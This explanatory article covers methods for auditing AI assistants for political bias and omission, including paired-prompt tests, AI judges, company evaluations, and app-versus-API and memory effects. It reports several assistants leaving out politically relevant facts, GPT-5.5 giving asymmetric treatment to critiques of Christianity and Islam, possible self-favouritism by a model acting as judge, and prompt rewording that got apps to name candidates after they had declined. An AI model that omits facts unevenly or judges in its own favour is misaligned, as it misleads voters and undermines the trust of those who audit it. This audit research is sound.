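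Gemini listed four developments favourable to Platner, including a poll lead and a *Time* cover, then mentioned scrutiny of his "past online footprint" without describing it. ChatGPT mentioned that his old Reddit posts were back at the centre of the campaign and described how Republicans were using them, but left out their content. Claude mentioned an older post in which he called himself a communist, but none of the newer material. Grok credited Fox's report.

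This is good evidence that these assistants can leave out facts many voters would want. The recency of the news doesn't fully explain the omissions, because Claude cited a *Time* profile published only the day before.

One query can't show how often the assistants leave the posts out, though. If three assistants each described the posts in half of their answers, all three would still leave them out one time in eight. The query also can't show that politics was the reason, because assistants may be more likely to mention stories that many outlets have covered, and Fox was looking for its own report. A test for political bias would also need to ask about a Republican with a comparable scandal that a single outlet reported at about the same time.

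The timing of a query matters too. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that NewsGuard got Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview to repeat a false allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas. AFP tested the tools after fact-checkers had debunked the story, and the tools cited the fact-checkers.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant mentions an ignored flood warning more often when the governor is a Republican than when the governor is a Democrat. The auditor asks about each governor many times and counts the answers that include the warning. Since an assistant's answers vary, the two counts will differ a little by chance. A standard approximation gives the number of answers needed about each governor:

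answers per side = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share of answers that include the fact, and d is the difference the auditor wants to detect. With this many answers, the test will detect a difference of that size 80% of the time. When no difference exists, it will wrongly report one 5% of the time.

The 16 comes from those two percentages. The difference between two shares has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of answers per side. The real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to pass the 5% threshold plus 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which rounds to 16.

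| Average share of answers with the fact | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 400 per side | 1,600 per side | 10,000 per side |
| 90% | 144 per side | 576 per side | 3,600 per side |

Detecting a ten-point difference between two rates near 50% takes 800 answers in total. An auditor can easily collect that many with a program that sends the questions, but a user who asked one question a day would need more than two years. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed.

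By the same formula, if the *Washington Post* asked each model 30 questions, it could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 37 points between two models. ChatGPT gave left-only answers 80% of the time, Claude 43% and Grok 40%, so 30 questions would be just enough to separate ChatGPT from Claude but far too few to separate Claude from Grok.

These figures apply to one fact in answers to one question. An auditor who checks 20 facts at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the assistant treats both parties alike. Also, 400 answers about a flood don't show how the assistant handles taxes or abortion. To measure a general lean, an auditor needs many different questions. Repeating each one adds less information than it seems to, because answers to the same question resemble each other. If an auditor collects eight answers to each of 50 questions, and answers to the same question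 have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 answers provide about as much information as 89 independent ones.

### Matched questions about opposite sides

In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published one of the most detailed paired-prompt tests, a method Forum AI tried on a small scale with voter ID laws. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched 50 subjects associated with the left to 50 associated with the right, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. The researchers asked each model to explain how good, how bad, how right and how wrong each subject was, with five wordings of each question, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

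One pair of prompts requested criticism of Christianity and of Islam. For Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, from sexual abuse to colonialism. For Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" on any religion, then offered a shorter critique that mostly blamed particular laws, movements and interpretations.

An AI judge compared the two answers in each pair using a list of 38 techniques in seven categories: information selection, framing, loaded language, credit and blame, choice of sources, deflection, and double standards of evidence. Information selection, the category closest to omission, includes cherry-picking, leaving out explanatory context, and reporting a side's successes while ignoring its failures. The judge rated each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias, and these ratings were averaged into a score for even rhetoric, called Sentiment Consistency.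 Another judge graded how helpful each answer was, and those grades were used to calculate a Helpfulness Consistency score.

A model could score well for even rhetoric by hedging about everything, while being unhelpful, or score well for helpfulness by arguing enthusiastically for whatever the user requests, while giving a slanted answer each time. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for even rhetoric and 76.3% for helpfulness.

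Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. They rewarded it for helpful answers and for answers that fell midway between a left-slanted and a right-slanted example. Its score for even rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model tested, so companies could probably improve their own models' scores fairly cheaply.

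It is less clear how much of this concerns omission. A pair of answers can lose marks for a loaded adjective as well as for a missing fact, so GPT-5.5's 38.0% doesn't show how often it leaves facts out. The prompts also request one-sided answers, and someone who asks for an argument that socialism is bad doesn't expect to hear the other side. Some of the pairs are poor matches, such as systemic racism and rugged individualism, empathy and logic, and the grocery chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Even a fair writer would describe the faults of each differently, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

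The helpfulness score also doesn't show whether a model favors one side, because the judge grades each answer on its own and the researchers average the grades. A model that fully helped the left and refused to help the right would get about the same score as one that partly helped both.

Phan and colleagues argue that each technique can be defensible on its own, so the overall bias is "only detectable in aggregate". This is convincing for omission. An answer may leave out the flood warning only because it is short. But if answers repeatedly leave it out for one party's governors and not for the other's, length can't explain the difference. Similarly, Fox's viewers grew warier of the channel only after watching CNN for a month.

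The argument is weaker for the other techniques, because a reader can notice scare quotes or a refusal in a single answer. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, just over half of the people who used a slanted model recognised the slant.

### When the judge is another model

People can't easily read thousands of answers, so most large audits use AI models as judges. The main judge in the Center for AI Safety's test, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models being judged. To see how much this mattered, Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

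All four judges ranked the specially trained model first and the untrained Qwen last, so the finding that training helped looks reliable. The order in between is less so. Among the six leading models that every judge scored, GPT-5.5 had the best average when it was the judge and the fourth best under each of the other three judges. The gaps were small, so this may not be favouritism, but it is a good reason to ignore small differences in such rankings. The trained model's score for even rhetoric also ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge.

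The judges learned from much of the same text, so their agreement can't rule out a shared bias. Omission is also harder to judge than rhetoric. A judge can see when one answer mentions a scandal and the matching answer doesn't, but if both leave out an important fact, the judge has to already know the fact and think of it to notice that it's missing.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, and that November it released its paired-prompt test for anyone to use. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example in which a model has to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that the act weakens it. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether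 the model engages equally with both requests. Other scores measure how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, two Claude models scored 94% and 95% on Anthropic's test, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic has an interest in a test on which its own models do well, but it released the test, so others could check newer models. Phan and colleagues did so in 2026, so the two tests can be compared on the same models.

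| Model | Even rhetoric (Center for AI Safety) | Helpfulness (Center for AI Safety) | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

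GPT-5.5 looks fair on Anthropic's paired-prompt test but slanted on another. The most likely explanation is that a model can write three full paragraphs for each side, which satisfies Anthropic's test, and still choose its facts or adjectives unevenly. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

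Two graders applying the same test can disagree about what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

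OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI publishes new metrics to gauge political bias in AI* (2025), the test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and an AI grader scored the answers for five kinds of bias. One of these, "asymmetric coverage", is close to omission. MediaPost defines it as emphasising one side where a question calls for several perspectives.

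OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. When bias appeared, asymmetric coverage was among its three most common forms, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). The Decoder reports that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

Unlike a paired-prompt test, OpenAI's test grades one answer at a time, so the grader can't find omissions by comparing it with a matching answer. The grader must also decide which questions have more than one legitimate side. A critic writing for the National Education Policy Center objects that covering both sides isn't always unbiased, and gives the flat-earth theory as an example of a topic where nobody needs both.

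OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias (PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*). Most of those answers aren't political. If about 4% are, as in the conversations that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* examined, then up to one political answer in 400 could show signs of bias. Even that is far below what outside tests have found, partly because those tests count different things and use harder prompts. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimate because they can't see the conversations.

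### The product people actually use

Most outside auditors, like the *Washington Post*, test models through an API instead of the app. An election study by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, shows why this matters. The studio asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races in 2026 and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%.

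The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple changes to the prompt got the apps to name candidates too, and that their choices largely matched his earlier results. The 97% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what ChatGPT tells voters, but it suggests a lean that could affect other answers.

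Describing Convovo's evidence about web searches, Parikh said that ChatGPT looked up the Democratic candidate more often and sometimes overlooked the Republican, while Grok was more likely to look up both. ChatGPT also searched more for healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A model is more likely to leave out a fact it never looked up, so search records can help an auditor work out why the fact is missing. Television transcripts don't show which stories a newsroom never looked into.

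Parikh also tested 30 races with web search turned off. ChatGPT's model still named 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined in the other five races. Grok declined in 27 races and named Democrats in the other three. So ChatGPT's lean seems to come largely from training and Grok's from searching, though 30 races is a small sample.

Auditors may not get a clear view of a model even when they test it through an API. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*, every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

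The difference between an assistant's app and its API varies. When Phan and colleagues imitated Claude's app by adding Anthropic's published instructions for it, the score for even rhetoric rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and the helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. In 2024, AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* found that Google had put election safeguards on Gemini's website but not on its API. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study in which Claude often gave wrong voting information. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive in the API, but the researchers had compared the app with the API and found similar results.

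An API test also misses what an assistant remembers about its user. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that avoided this problem by testing real accounts. Just before the midterms, 160 people in five states installed a browser extension that asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation in ChatGPT's answers.

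With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, 19% of answers moved at least a point closer to the user's party, and 14% moved at least a point further away. The sources and tone hardly changed, so Princeton CITP attributes the shift to what the answers emphasised. For example, the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% with memory on. AI judges scored the slant of each answer but did not count missing facts, so the study did not directly test tailored omission, though its method could easily be used to do so.

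### Answers that change over time

An audit shows how an assistant behaved on the days it was tested. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a repeat of the test about a week after the vote. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to people seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information, but none did afterwards. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 such answers before the vote and 34 of 616 after it. The researchers had changed the questions to the past tense, so they can't tell whether the date or the wording made the difference.

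Scores also rise and fall between releases. On the Center for AI Safety's test, GPT-5 scored 86.8% for helpfulness, GPT-5.2 50.8% and GPT-5.5 76.3%. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations, compared two releases of Grok. It found a change in political behaviour that current audits miss because they test what an assistant tells an average user.

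Auditors who see a new version number at least know to test again. But companies also update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a model with the same name may have changed. Sometimes the whole product changes. CyberScoop reports that between two rounds of an election study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election questions in incognito mode and gave only links.

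The largest attempt to follow such changes, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million answers. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". They associated Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy".

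The researchers don't claim that the change of candidate caused these shifts, but their design helps narrow down the causes. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* explains that some of the questions should have stable answers whatever is in the news. If those answers suddenly change, a model update is a more likely cause than an event. An auditor could look for omissions the same way, by asking about the flood every day and recording when the warning disappears from the answers.

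A broadcaster's past omissions are easier to detect than an assistant's. Researchers can still count the words in Fox's transcripts from September 2020, but once a company withdraws or alters a model, outsiders can't question the old version and have only the answers that someone saved at the time. Chara Podimata, one of the MIT researchers, wants a study like theirs for every American election.

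### Which facts belonged in the answer

An auditor cannot learn what a complete answer would have contained just by collecting more answers. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) faced a simpler version of this problem in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*. Before the 2024 European and American elections, they used automated browsers to collect thousands of pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers. They counted how often each party or political issue appeared, and then had to decide how often each should have appeared.

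Giving every party an equal share of mentions would treat a tiny party like a governing one, while basing shares on past votes would favour established parties. If a party has 10% support in the polls, 20% of news coverage and 15% of mentions, it is overrepresented relative to the polls but underrepresented relative to the news. Damião and colleagues therefore compared mentions with past votes, polls and news coverage. In Europe, search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than any of the three would predict, so the finding doesn't depend on which one is used. The chatbots' answers were more balanced, though the researchers found some evidence that they overrepresented the far right and the Greens.

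Facts are harder to handle than parties because no poll shows how much attention each fact deserves. Fox thought Platner's Reddit posts were a major development, while his campaign would probably have chosen the *Time* cover. An auditor can ask experts from both parties to agree on a list of important facts, as Forum AI did when defining good answers to news questions. It helps to write the list before seeing any answers, because someone who reads the answers first can always find a missing fact.

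The auditor's list can have gaps too. If it contains only eight of the ten facts about the governor's flood response, an assistant that gives those eight will look complete. An auditor can fill some of those gaps by pooling facts from several assistants, but pooling won't add any fact that all of them omit.
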